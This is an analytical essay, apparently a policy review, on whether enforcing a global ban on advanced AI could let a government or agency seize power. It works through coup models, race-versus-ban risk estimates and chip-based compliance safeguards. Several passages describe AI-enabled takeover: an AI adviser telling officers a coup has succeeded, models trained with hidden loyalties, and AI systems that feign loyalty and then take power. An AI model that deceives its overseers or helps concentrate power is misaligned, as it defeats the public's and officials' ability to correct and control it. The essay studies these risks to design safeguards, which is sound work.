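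A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's ceiling, would take about 29 days on a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, or nine and a half months on a cluster of 10,000. Intelligence services could probably find even the smaller cluster, but in this case the enforcer's own services would be hiding it, perhaps at a lightly inspected military site.

Governments have broken arms agreements that they were responsible for upholding. The Soviet Union was one of three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but they learned the true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, whereas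 an AI project might need a few hundred, and fewer if AI did much of the research.

The comparison is imperfect, because the convention had no inspectors and the Soviet government could silence its scientists and newspapers. A democratic enforcer under a treaty with inspections would find it harder to cheat. But it would gain much more from cheating successfully than from pulling ahead in a race, where strong competitors would still be close behind. Under a ban, everyone else would have stopped development, and companies might need months or years to reassemble their teams and get permission to train. A binding regime therefore makes exclusive access much less likely, but more valuable to anyone who obtains it.

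### The guardianship dilemma

A simple model of the guardianship dilemma shows what a group of guards, such as army officers, would weigh up before seizing power. Let p be the chance that a coup succeeds, V the value of the prize, L the loss if it fails, and w the value of staying loyal. The group does better by attempting the coup if:

pV − (1 − p)L > w

Solving for p gives a cut-off:

p > (w + L) / (V + L)

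If V is 100, L is 50 and w is 10, the cut-off is 60/150, or 0.4. The group expects to gain by trying if it thinks its chance of success is more than 40 per cent.

Most officers in stable democracies don't think this way, and the formula can account for that. If an officer values loyalty to the constitution as highly as ruling the country, w is 100 and the cut-off is 1, so no coup would be worth attempting. An AI system has no such loyalty unless someone trains it to be loyal.

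AI staff could raise p, because fewer people would have to cooperate. Suppose that each participant again has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or leaking the plan, and that the coup would succeed 80 per cent of the time if nobody did either. With 200 participants, p is 0.8 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 11 per cent. With ten, it is about 72 per cent. On these invented numbers, the coup would be worth attempting for the plotters if it needed fewer than 69 participants.

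AI could also help plotters who still needed human soldiers. Coups often succeed because people stop resisting once they believe the coup has already succeeded. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers all rely on the same AI adviser. Whoever controlled the adviser could tell every officer at the same time that the rest of the army supported the coup.

The other terms can change too, as the table shows.

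| Situation | V | L | w | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40% |
| The new ruler can replace supporters with AI and needn't share power | 200 | 50 | 10 | 24% |
| The plotters control the prosecutors who would charge them | 100 | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| The agency expects the government to close it soon | 100 | 50 | 0 | 33% |
| Staff have secure and respected careers | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60% |
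| Failure leads to certain and severe punishment | 100 | 200 | 10 | 70% |

Weak deterrence is a particular worry with an executive such as a president. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on tampering with models, gives criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider who gets caught. That should deter an engineer, but it would deter a president much less, since the prosecutors work for the president.

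### When guards stay loyal

One way to keep an army loyal is to pay it well. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson 2010) studies what kind of army a government builds when it recognises the danger of a coup. According to the summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie 2014), a ruler who can credibly promise soldiers high future pay will do so (raising w in the simple model), and otherwise will keep the army small (lowering p). A government that feared its own AI enforcers might similarly leave them too weak to catch smugglers.

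*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a rich elite that builds a strong army to prevent democracy. If democracy comes anyway, the soldiers expect the new government to cut the army as soon as it can. They therefore don't believe its promises of future pay and may stage a coup first. Costa Rica avoided this problem by disbanding its army in 1949 and has remained a democracy. In Guatemala and El Salvador, elites built armies to repress the poor, and those armies grew strong enough to take power for themselves.

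An AI enforcement agency could face the same uncertainty about its future. If the ban is supposed to end once researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, the agency's staff know they will then lose their powers and perhaps their jobs. Few inspectors would stage a coup over that, but the leaders of an armed agency with exclusive access to frontier AI would have more to lose, and much more to gain by seizing power before the ban ends.

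Acemoglu and colleagues also find that oil and other natural resources make coups against new democracies more likely, because whoever takes power gets the revenue. An exempt AI project would be a similar prize, since it could earn enormous sums and a small group could run it without much help from the population. A binding regime reduces the danger of a coup by not creating that prize, much as Costa Rica reduced it by not keeping an army.

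A companion paper, *Persistence of Civil Wars* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2009), describes another way to make the promise believable. A government can build an army so large that nobody can cut it later. The soldiers then have no need for a coup, but the country has to keep making concessions to them. The equivalent for AI would be an enforcement agency that no later Congress could close, which is a poor outcome even if the agency never breaks the law.

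McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual account of the dilemma leaves out what happens after the coup. The plotters inherit the state's enemies. If they have a chance s of surviving the foreign threat, whether or not they stage a coup, the prize is worth only sV and staying loyal only sw. The cut-off becomes:

p > (sw + L) / (sV + L)

With the original numbers, it rises from 0.4 to 0.55 if s is 0.5, and to 0.74 if s is 0.2. A serious threat therefore makes guards more loyal. Other researchers have found that coups are less common during wars and international crises. That fits this account, but there are other possible explanations, such as soldiers at war having fewer opportunities to stage a coup.

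McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma has a solution if the ruler knows how serious the threat is. Such a ruler can always keep the army loyal by limiting its resources, though this sometimes weakens the defence. Coups happen in their model only when the army knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat gives the army a lot of resources, and a general who knows the threat is small can then seize power without much fear of having to face it.

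This is worrying for AI enforcement, because most of what politicians knew about secret AI projects would come from the agencies that look for them. An agency that wanted more money and power would have a reason to exaggerate the threat, and a president or a congressional committee would find it hard to check the agency's claims. If legislators gave the agency extraordinary powers to fight a hidden Chinese project that the agency knew didn't exist, they would recreate the one situation in which the model predicts a coup. Independent intelligence about the threat would help, so a legislature might want its own analysts or access to an ally's.

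How much a foreign threat protects against a coup would also depend on the regime. In a binding regime, plotters would have to worry that another country might break the ban during their takeover. Plotters inside an exempt enforcer that had disarmed every rival would not have this worry. Disarming those rivals would also remove one of the guards' reasons to stay loyal.

All three explanations have critics. McMahon and Slantchev object that Besley and Robinson's theory can't explain why coups happen, since in it the ruler always avoids them. They also doubt the claim that a new democracy can't believably promise to keep paying its soldiers, because it can't disband an army overnight and the continuing danger of a coup gives it a good reason to pay. Their own account depends on how far a ruler and an army disagree about a threat, which is hard to measure.

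These theories mostly concern dictatorships and young democracies, so they apply only loosely to the United States. They also assume that the ruler is the one in danger, but with AI the ruler could be the plotter. Rulers have always had to worry about their guards, and this has helped to protect everyone else. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers can betray a dictator without a coup by declining to fight an uprising. In Ukraine in 2004, according to a *New York Times* account that Amegashie cites, senior intelligence officers warned that using force against peaceful protesters was illegal and that the army would defend the protesters. AI guards that never stood aside would solve the guardianship dilemma for a president, but they would leave the public worse off by removing this protection.

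### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends rules for how governments and companies may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and wider access to information and capabilities. The table lists the main safeguards, the dangers they address, and a difficulty each would face inside an enforcing state.

| Danger | Safeguard | Difficulty inside an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup; let no one person command enough military AI to stage one | The executive interprets the law for its own agencies |
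| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits with access to models, training data and code | The government's existing AI testers work for the executive |
| Exclusive access | Share the best AI with auditors, several agencies and legislators from all major parties | Every additional user makes it more likely that the technology leaks |
| Dependence on one developer | Build military AI with systems from several independent projects | An exempt regime may leave only one project |

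Control over weapons is the most direct protection against a coup. Forethought suggests keeping human officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted a large force would still need subordinates to cooperate. Alternatively, each order could require approval from several people, and a court could veto unlawful ones. A stricter rule would forbid autonomous weapons to fire on citizens at home, leaving human soldiers to deal with any uprising. An enforcing state would lose little by adopting that rule, because it would rarely need autonomous weapons for inspections in its own country.

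Audits need auditors with a reason to look for the problem. Dillingham and colleagues observe that American agencies have good reason to look for AI that favours a company or a foreign power, but no incentive to look for AI that favours the executive. Companies might introduce a bias toward the executive without being asked, to win a contract or get a model approved faster. Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress, perhaps in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, the congressional research agency that closed in 1995. The team could test the commercial models that officials already use and report to Congress. To examine a secret enforcement system properly, it would also need the system's weights and training data, which the executive might refuse to hand over.

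Sharing access is the safeguard that conflicts most with an AI ban. Forethought would share general planning and strategy tools widely, give cyber tools first to the people who protect important systems, and have several government bodies supervise weapons research. If the ban also bound the enforcing state, there would be no AI beyond the limits to share unless somebody was cheating. An exempt enforcer would have to choose between trusting more people with dangerous AI and leaving it with a few. Forethought strongly advises against giving only one actor access, and suggests that a moderately large group whose members supervise each other can reduce the risk of both coups and leaks.

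A determined leader could dismantle many of these protections. Forethought replies that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as contract terms between the government and its suppliers. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic is evidence against relying on such terms. A better reply is that many potential plotters are opportunists. Someone who would never spend years arranging a coup might still take advantage of an army that already obeyed whoever held a single password, and fairly modest safeguards could prevent that situation.

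### Reasons to doubt that a coup would work

The AI that Davidson and his co-authors describe did not exist when they wrote. Models have since become much better at intellectual work, including programming, but robots haven't replaced soldiers, who can still refuse orders. A ban that took effect soon and bound everyone might therefore halt AI development before it made the most dramatic kinds of coup possible. It would do less to prevent a slower takeover, in which an elected leader used existing models for surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecution.

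Plotters would also have rivals inside the state. The United States has several armed services, state governments with their own National Guards, and intelligence agencies that compete with one another. An attempt by the enforcement agency would alarm most of them. An executive coup can fail quickly. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it gave some of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

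The Korean case is good evidence that institutions in a modern democracy can defeat a president who controls the army. But the vote might not have taken place if machines had guarded the building instead of people. Plotters also don't have to defeat the whole state. In past coups, a few battalions have been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a more general objection.

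That 2026 paper argues that concentrated power alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent loss of control will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. If the enforcer is exempt from the limits on AI development, that explanation is fairly complete, because the people who might correct it have much weaker AI and the enforcer can lawfully stop them from developing better systems. If the limits also bind the enforcer, the explanation must also include a secret project that succeeds before anyone exposes it.

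The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup. The experiments on hidden loyalties used models that researchers had deliberately altered, and the theories of military coups are about human generals. This evidence can show which arrangements are more dangerous than others, but it can't support a believable estimate of how likely a coup is.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. Forethought notes that a leader might seize power with systems that only pretended to be loyal, and then lose it to them. A cautious plotter who understood this risk would put p much lower while nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably obedient. A pause is meant to give researchers time to solve that problem. If they succeed, superintelligence will be safer for everyone to build, but a would-be dictator will also lose a good reason to hesitate.

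## Whether an unrestrained AI race would concentrate power more

Someone could seize power by using the enforcement of an AI ban, but that is a good reason to reject the ban only if the alternative is safer. Supporters of limits think an unrestrained race is much worse, because the winner could hold a technology that nobody else could resist. Opponents are more afraid of a state that can stop everyone else from developing AI. Much of the disagreement is about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how long a ban would have to last.

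### Who would control the winning system

Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, a private company will build superintelligence, perhaps together with government agencies and with very little public oversight. If the company made the system obedient, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. They could have unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. Scher and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at this number, but it roughly matches the size of a company's top management plus a few officials.

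Power over AI is already in few hands. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Dario Amodei was uneasy that it had concentrated so quickly and partly by chance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls a race among a handful of unconstrained companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But Karpf also notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down, and thinks society should stop entrusting him with so much power. If the companies ran a slowdown themselves, the same few people would stay in charge.

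A race between governments could also concentrate power. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. Supporters of such a project usually argue that a democracy must get superintelligence before an authoritarian state does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise this argument on its own assumptions. They argue that if superintelligence could defeat the Chinese armed forces, it could also defeat anyone inside the United States. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Democracy would survive only if these people were competent and well-meaning. A race makes this worse because the developers would have to work quickly and in secret, with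 little time to make the system answerable to courts and voters.

Katzke and Futerman add that protecting the project from foreign spies might require intense surveillance and extreme centralisation. So in a race, a country's security agencies would still police its AI researchers, but for leaks instead of forbidden research. The agencies might also control the world's best AI.

As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, the argument assumes that superintelligence would bring a very fast jump in military power. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. That would weaken both the case for racing and this argument against it.

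The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that superintelligence ("ASI") would end the balance of power no matter who built it. Suppose DARPA, the US military's research agency, built the first one and the head of the programme decided to take over. If the president sent the army to capture the data centres, the system could defeat it. Congress could pass a law ordering DARPA to hand the system over, but would be even less able to enforce its order.

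The essay describes two possible ways to avoid concentrating power. The first is for AI to improve slowly while many people have access to each generation, so that no new system can overpower all the copies of the previous one. This would be hard to arrange because the best models need enormous data centres, and distributing the models widely makes misuse easier. The second is for the superintelligence itself to refuse orders that violate people's liberties. Laws might require developers to build in that refusal and open their training to auditors, but the laws would have to take effect while developers were still weak enough to obey them. A system that nobody could persuade to stop protecting democracy would also be hard to correct if its designers had made a mistake.

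A reader who replied to the essay expects a messier result. Dozens of serious developers are competing in several countries, so perhaps none will get far enough ahead to dominate. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan but couldn't establish stable government there. People inside a project have their own interests, and some would leak or sabotage an illegitimate plan. The data centres would also depend on the host country for electricity.

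These objections are good if the winning system is only somewhat better than human experts, but weaker if it is superintelligent, because AI staff and robots could then replace many of the people who might refuse to help. The reply also mentions that nuclear weapons didn't lead to totalitarianism, but unlike such a system, they can't run a police force. The claim about one to ten people therefore seems plausible if a single project pulls far ahead, but much too confident if several stay close together.

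### Whether countries have to race

Some people who dislike the race think dropping out would be worse. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He proposes slowing down without stopping. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

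*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this is far too short. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research now and try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing, while slowing China down. That fallback would be close to an exempt-enforcer regime.

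How much coercion a deal needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, both countries get 10 if they both hold back and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if:

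10q > 2q + (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Inspections could probably provide that much confidence without giving anyone sweeping powers. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would keep the deal. If it were worth 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough, and only the threat of punishment could hold the deal together.

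Katzke and Futerman think winning the race is worth little because the winner risks a war, a system it can't control, and the loss of its own democracy. However, a country's leaders decide whether it races, and a president who expected to control the superintelligence personally might see the concentration of power as a reason to race.

### The case against a power that can stop everyone

Critics of Bostrom's argument for global policing reply that any authority strong enough to stop every country and laboratory would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments have caused some of the worst disasters in history inside their own borders, such as the famine under Mao that killed tens of millions. An authority that believed it could never safely give up control would have a reason to treat its political opponents as a threat to humanity. It would also want to stay ahead of the people it governed,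 so it might suppress harmless inventions while developing dangerous ones for itself. It might not use its power to reduce risk well either, just as many governments that could tax pollution subsidise it instead.

This is a strong argument against a permanent world government that watches everybody, but it applies less to a treaty that limits AI chips and leaves separate countries in place. The point about dangerous inventions is the most relevant here, because it almost exactly describes an enforcer that is exempt from its own rules. An enforcer bound by those rules would have to break them before it could do the same.

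The same critics would prefer many people to invent things at once, since defences are then more likely to arrive in time. But somebody still has to put those defences in place. Scher and colleagues think AI might eventually help secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a period when AI can attack these systems and nobody has finished securing them.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes a more historical argument in *All Watched Over* (2026). He writes that, in hindsight, Senator McCarthy's hunt for communists and the NSA's collection of everyone's phone records weren't worth the loss of freedom, even though there were many Soviet spies in the United States and the terrorists were real. He expects that trying to be perfectly safe from every AI risk would fail and take away people's liberty. He concludes that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence,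 including the government, a careful AI company, or the AI itself.

Past overreactions are a good reason to distrust officials who ask for new powers. But we can't infer from them whether superintelligence is less dangerous than officials claim, because no earlier threat was much like it. Barak isn't defending the present race either. He worries that power could concentrate by default, because better AI needs ever larger data centres that few can afford. So his objection applies to the winner of a race as well as to an exempt enforcer. A regime that also binds its enforcer fits his principle better, but he would still have reason to worry about surveillance.

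Enforcement might also create some of the people it is supposed to stop. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* describes a vicious circle. Growing surveillance and policing slowly make a society totalitarian, which radicalises more people. A few of them want to destroy civilisation, so the authorities need still more surveillance. Ćirković names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković gives no figures for how often this happens. The effect would also matter little while dangerous AI takes thousands of chips, because an embittered loner couldn't build it. But a researcher who resented the ban for outlawing their work might still join a secret project.

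Opponents of a pause also worry that the resulting compute overhang could concentrate power suddenly. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, whoever was ready first could train a vastly better model within months, and everyone else would have little time to respond. During the pause, safety researchers would have had only older and weaker models to test their ideas on.

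Governments could lift the ban in steps instead. Tripling the training limit every year would raise it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about six years. That would make a sudden jump less likely, but officials would have to decide who could train at each new limit, and they might well determine the winner when they issued the first few permits.

### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that helps explain why both sides could be right. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too powerful, the "despotic Leviathan", suppresses society, while one that is too weak, the "absent Leviathan", can't keep order or protect anyone's rights.

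The corridor is narrow because the state and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can change which is stronger. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that industrial jobs helped democracy. Factory workers could organise in large numbers and were hard to suppress, so rulers had to make concessions. AI that replaced most workers would presumably weaken this pressure.

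Advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It could make surveillance so cheap that the state can watch everyone and punish every small offence. It could also help companies and private groups hide their money, organise outside the law and outperform public agencies, until people stop seeing the state as legitimate.

Those who fear enforcement mainly worry that it would lead to despotism. A race could start by weakening governments instead, as AI companies become more capable than the governments that are supposed to regulate them. But if one company or agency won, it could rule more thoroughly than any existing state, so the race could still end in despotism.

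The balance also depends on a country's history and institutions. A powerful enforcement agency is safer in a country with independent courts, strong regional governments and a press that officials can't intimidate. The draft treaty relies on both the United States and China. The United States still has many of these safeguards, but its president has dismissed members of some of the bodies meant to supervise the executive. China is already on the despotic side. A national register of chips and researchers would give its government another means of control, but a Chinese superintelligence would strengthen that government far more.

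### Comparing the risks

A simple model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that in each year of a ban there is a chance h that somebody uses the enforcement system to end democratic government. If h never changes, the chance that this happens within T years is:

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If the annual risk, h, is 0.5 per cent, the total risk over thirty years is about 14 per cent. Keeping that total to 10 per cent would require an annual risk of about 0.35 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows what h is.

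| Annual risk | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% | 64% |

The total risk depends heavily on how long the restrictions last. A five-year pause with an annual risk of 1 per cent is safer than a thirty-year ban with half that annual risk. The annual risk might also rise, especially if cheaper training forced the enforcer to monitor smaller and smaller computers. If it started at 0.1 per cent and grew by a tenth each year, the total over thirty years would be about 15 per cent, with most of the risk in the last ten years.

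Democracies can also fail without an AI ban, so only the risk that a ban adds counts against enforcement. Lührmann and Rooney found a 75 per cent increase in the risk of democratic erosion under states of emergency. If a ban raised the annual risk of democracy ending by the same proportion, from 0.2 to 0.35 per cent, the thirty-year risk would rise from about 6 to 10 per cent, and the ban would account for about four of those ten percentage points. The comparison is loose because erosion is often much milder than the end of democracy.

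The risk from racing is a × c, where a is the chance that the race produces superintelligence within the same thirty years, and c is the chance that superintelligence would then leave a few people in permanent control. If a is 90 per cent and c is 40 per cent, the risk is 36 per cent, far more than the 14 per cent from enforcement. If a is only 10 per cent, the risk falls to 4 per cent, and enforcement looks worse.

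The result of the comparison can therefore depend on how close superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If those experts are right, and superintelligence follows soon after, a is high. Someone who expects superintelligence late in the century should find a thirty-year ban starting now much harder to justify, at least as a way of preventing tyranny.

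A ban may only postpone the danger, though. Let d be the chance that superintelligence leaves a few people in permanent control if somebody builds it after the ban. If superintelligence is certain to come eventually with or without a ban, the ban reduces the total risk only if:

(1 − h)ᵀ > (1 − c) / (1 − d)

Suppose c is 40 per cent and the world uses the extra time well enough to bring d down to 20 per cent. The ban could then last about 57 years before it did more harm than good if the annual risk were 0.5 per cent, but only 14 years if it were 2 per cent. If d is no lower than c, even a short ban makes tyranny more likely, because it adds the risks of enforcement without reducing the later danger.

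A ban helps against tyranny only if someone uses the time to work out how to govern superintelligence. Scher and colleagues agree that governments would need time for this, probably years, but they only suggest that world leaders may want to require a solution to power concentration before lifting the ban. Research on making AI obedient would not be enough, because a dictator would want an obedient superintelligence.

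If the state enforcing limits on AI development is exempt from them, its citizens would face the dangers of the enforcement system and of a single winner at the same time. That could easily leave them less protected against tyranny than a race between several developers would.

The model leaves out the main reason for a ban, which is that a superintelligence nobody controls might kill everyone. Someone who thinks this likely could accept a considerable risk of tyranny to prevent it. The model also treats a dictatorship under a ban as equally bad as one with superintelligence. Dictatorships often fall, but a ruler with an obedient superintelligence might stay in power forever. If only a quarter of takeovers under a ban became permanent, the 14 per cent risk of takeover would mean a 3.5 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. But that fraction could be much higher, because a dictator who took over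 the enforcer would control the chips and could exempt one project from the ban.

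## Rules and technical designs that limit the enforcer

Better safeguards would let a ban on advanced AI last longer without raising the total risk that somebody captures the system enforcing it. For example, cutting the annual risk from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent would let the ban last about five times as long. Most proposed safeguards change who has to agree before the enforcer can act, or what happens by default if they don't agree.

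### Chips that prove compliance

Inspectors who can read a company's code and training data can also copy them, or search them for something to use against the company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that would let a company prove it had followed the rules without revealing its code or data. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle all data entering or leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processor would record what the AI chip did and sign the record with a secret key. Thousands of these processors could combine their records into one statement, for example that a training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, without revealing the exact total. If anybody tampered with the case, a sensor would cause the key to be erased, and the processor could no longer sign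 anything.

The secured computers that Baker and colleagues propose for checking compliance could work with existing AI chips. Inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the company would control the room and limit how much information left it. A test that reports only pass or fail releases one bit. A model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so inspectors could run thousands of tests without stealing a useful part of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features built into chips.

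This privacy makes the answers less precise. A one-bit answer can show that a company failed a test but not why, and an innocent company might have to reveal much more to clear its name. Even one bit can reveal too much if the question is whether a training set contains a particular person's medical records. Companies could ask to see the tests in advance, but showing them would help dishonest companies prepare.

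Chip security is a bigger obstacle. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020. They estimate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and another four years to get enough of them installed. Ansari argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. This standard is more realistic, but it only helps if someone independent of the enforcer examines the evidence.

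A government could also hide a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that two rival blocs each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and that the device lock itself if the outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust, but leaves hidden clusters to other methods.

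### Chips that can also forbid

A guarantee processor that only reports gives the government no new way to stop anyone. The owner knows what each report contains and can refuse to send it. But with different software, the same hardware could block any computation that broke a set of rules, or stop the chip when its licence expired. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever wrote those rules could easily exert great power over how people use the chips.

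The freedom to refuse a report may be worth little in practice. Baker and colleagues note that a regime could presume that uncooperative parties have broken the rules, and the draft treaty requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify. But somebody then has to come and switch them off, so a judge or a reluctant official can still obstruct this.

Chips that block forbidden work have a privacy advantage over chips that only report it. Aarne and Petrie think that if chips could reliably block such work on their own, governments could leave most of them largely untracked and uninspected. People who worry mainly about surveillance might therefore prefer blocking, but anyone more worried about a president who could switch chips off should prefer chips that only report.

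Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a state licenses its own chips through a few machines, and foreign inspectors monitor those machines' communications. The inspectors would notice a hidden cluster because it would need licences too, but they couldn't shut anything down. This protects one state from another, but not a company from its own government if that government won't renew its licence.

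Chips that only report violations, rather than blocking them, may also keep an agreement more stable. In a simple model by Aarne and Petrie, a state values winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating first is then worthwhile only if it gives the state more than about a 74 per cent chance of winning, since 1/(1.5 × 0.9) is about 0.74. If the chips only report violations, the other side can start racing as soon as it discovers the cheating. If they block violations, the other side first has to find a way to unlock its own chips, which gives the cheat a longer lead.

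### Who could block a change of rules

If chips enforce rules, no single government should be able to change those rules alone. Aarne and Petrie propose that a fixed group of major states or blocs must all sign each new set of rules. Each set would expire after a period such as three months, so nobody could keep using an old one. If these states or blocs couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the current ones.

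Suppose the approvers are the United States, China, the European Union, India and a group of smaller states. In January all five sign rules that last until the end of March. In February the United States proposes to slow down a type of chip that mainly Chinese companies use. China refuses to sign, so the proposal fails. In March any three approvers can extend the January rules. If three refuse, every chip under the system stops in April.

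In general, if k of n approvers must sign, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block a decision. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.)

| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules by consensus | 5 of 5 | 1 | One state protects a loophole that benefits it |
| New rules by supermajority | 4 of 5 | 2 | Four states write rules that harm the fifth |
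| Extension by majority | 3 of 5 | 3 | Three states threaten to let everyone's chips stop |
| Extension by any approver | 1 of 5 | 5 | One state secretly keeps the old rules for its own chips |

The secret extension in the last row would work because a chip can't detect that newer rules exist. After all five states sign a stricter set, one of them could sign an extension of the old set and use it in a few of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approver keep its key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which would prevent conflicting signatures, but they leave the details to further research.

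The rule requiring every approver's consent has a more dangerous weakness. A state that found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could veto any fix and remain the only state free of the limits, even though nobody had agreed to exempt it.

Consent also takes time, and five governments might spend months negotiating a rule against a training method that someone could use next week. The draft treaty's thirty-day emergency changes are much faster, but one official makes them. A middle course would let three of the five approvers impose a restriction for thirty days and require all five to agree to extend it. It would also have to bar those three from imposing the restriction again on the same facts.

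If any one of the five states can license an individual chip, the chip stops working only if all five refuse. This makes it hard to shut down a company for political reasons, but one careless or corrupt state could keep a violator running. A sensible rule would require one state's signature for ordinary use and all five for very large training runs.

All of these approvers are governments. A president who controlled the American key could still agree with four foreign leaders on a rule that hurt domestic opponents. A country could split its key, so that its signature also needed the consent of a legislative committee or a court. Aarne and Petrie consider letting several independent representatives of one state vote separately, but expect governments to make them vote together.

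### Leaving small computers out

The simplest protection for ordinary people is to keep the restrictions off their computers. Aarne and Petrie would build restrictions only into specialised AI chips, never into personal communication devices. Petrie and colleagues add a set of permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would remain even if a chip's licence expired. A small cluster with a slow external connection could run anything. Larger clusters could always run certain approved programs, such as an existing model with its safeguards in place. A government that withheld licences could keep a company from developing new models, but couldn't stop a newspaper or an opposition party from using an approved one.

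No later government can revoke these permissions, which protects people but also keeps later governments from correcting mistakes in them. If researchers discovered that an approved model could help someone make a biological weapon, the chips would keep running it. Better algorithms would also make small clusters more dangerous over time. Petrie and colleagues consider the idea technically very challenging.

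Another option is to let the rules become looser but never stricter. This would prevent officials who wanted more control from gradually tightening them. But the first rules would have to be very strict, because nobody could add a restriction after discovering a new danger.

### Limits in domestic law

Statutes can limit officials in ways that hardware can't. Congress could allow the enforcer to use its records only to find forbidden AI development, and prohibit it from giving them to the police, tax officials or immigration authorities. American law already bars the Census Bureau from giving anyone's answers to the police or the courts, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years.

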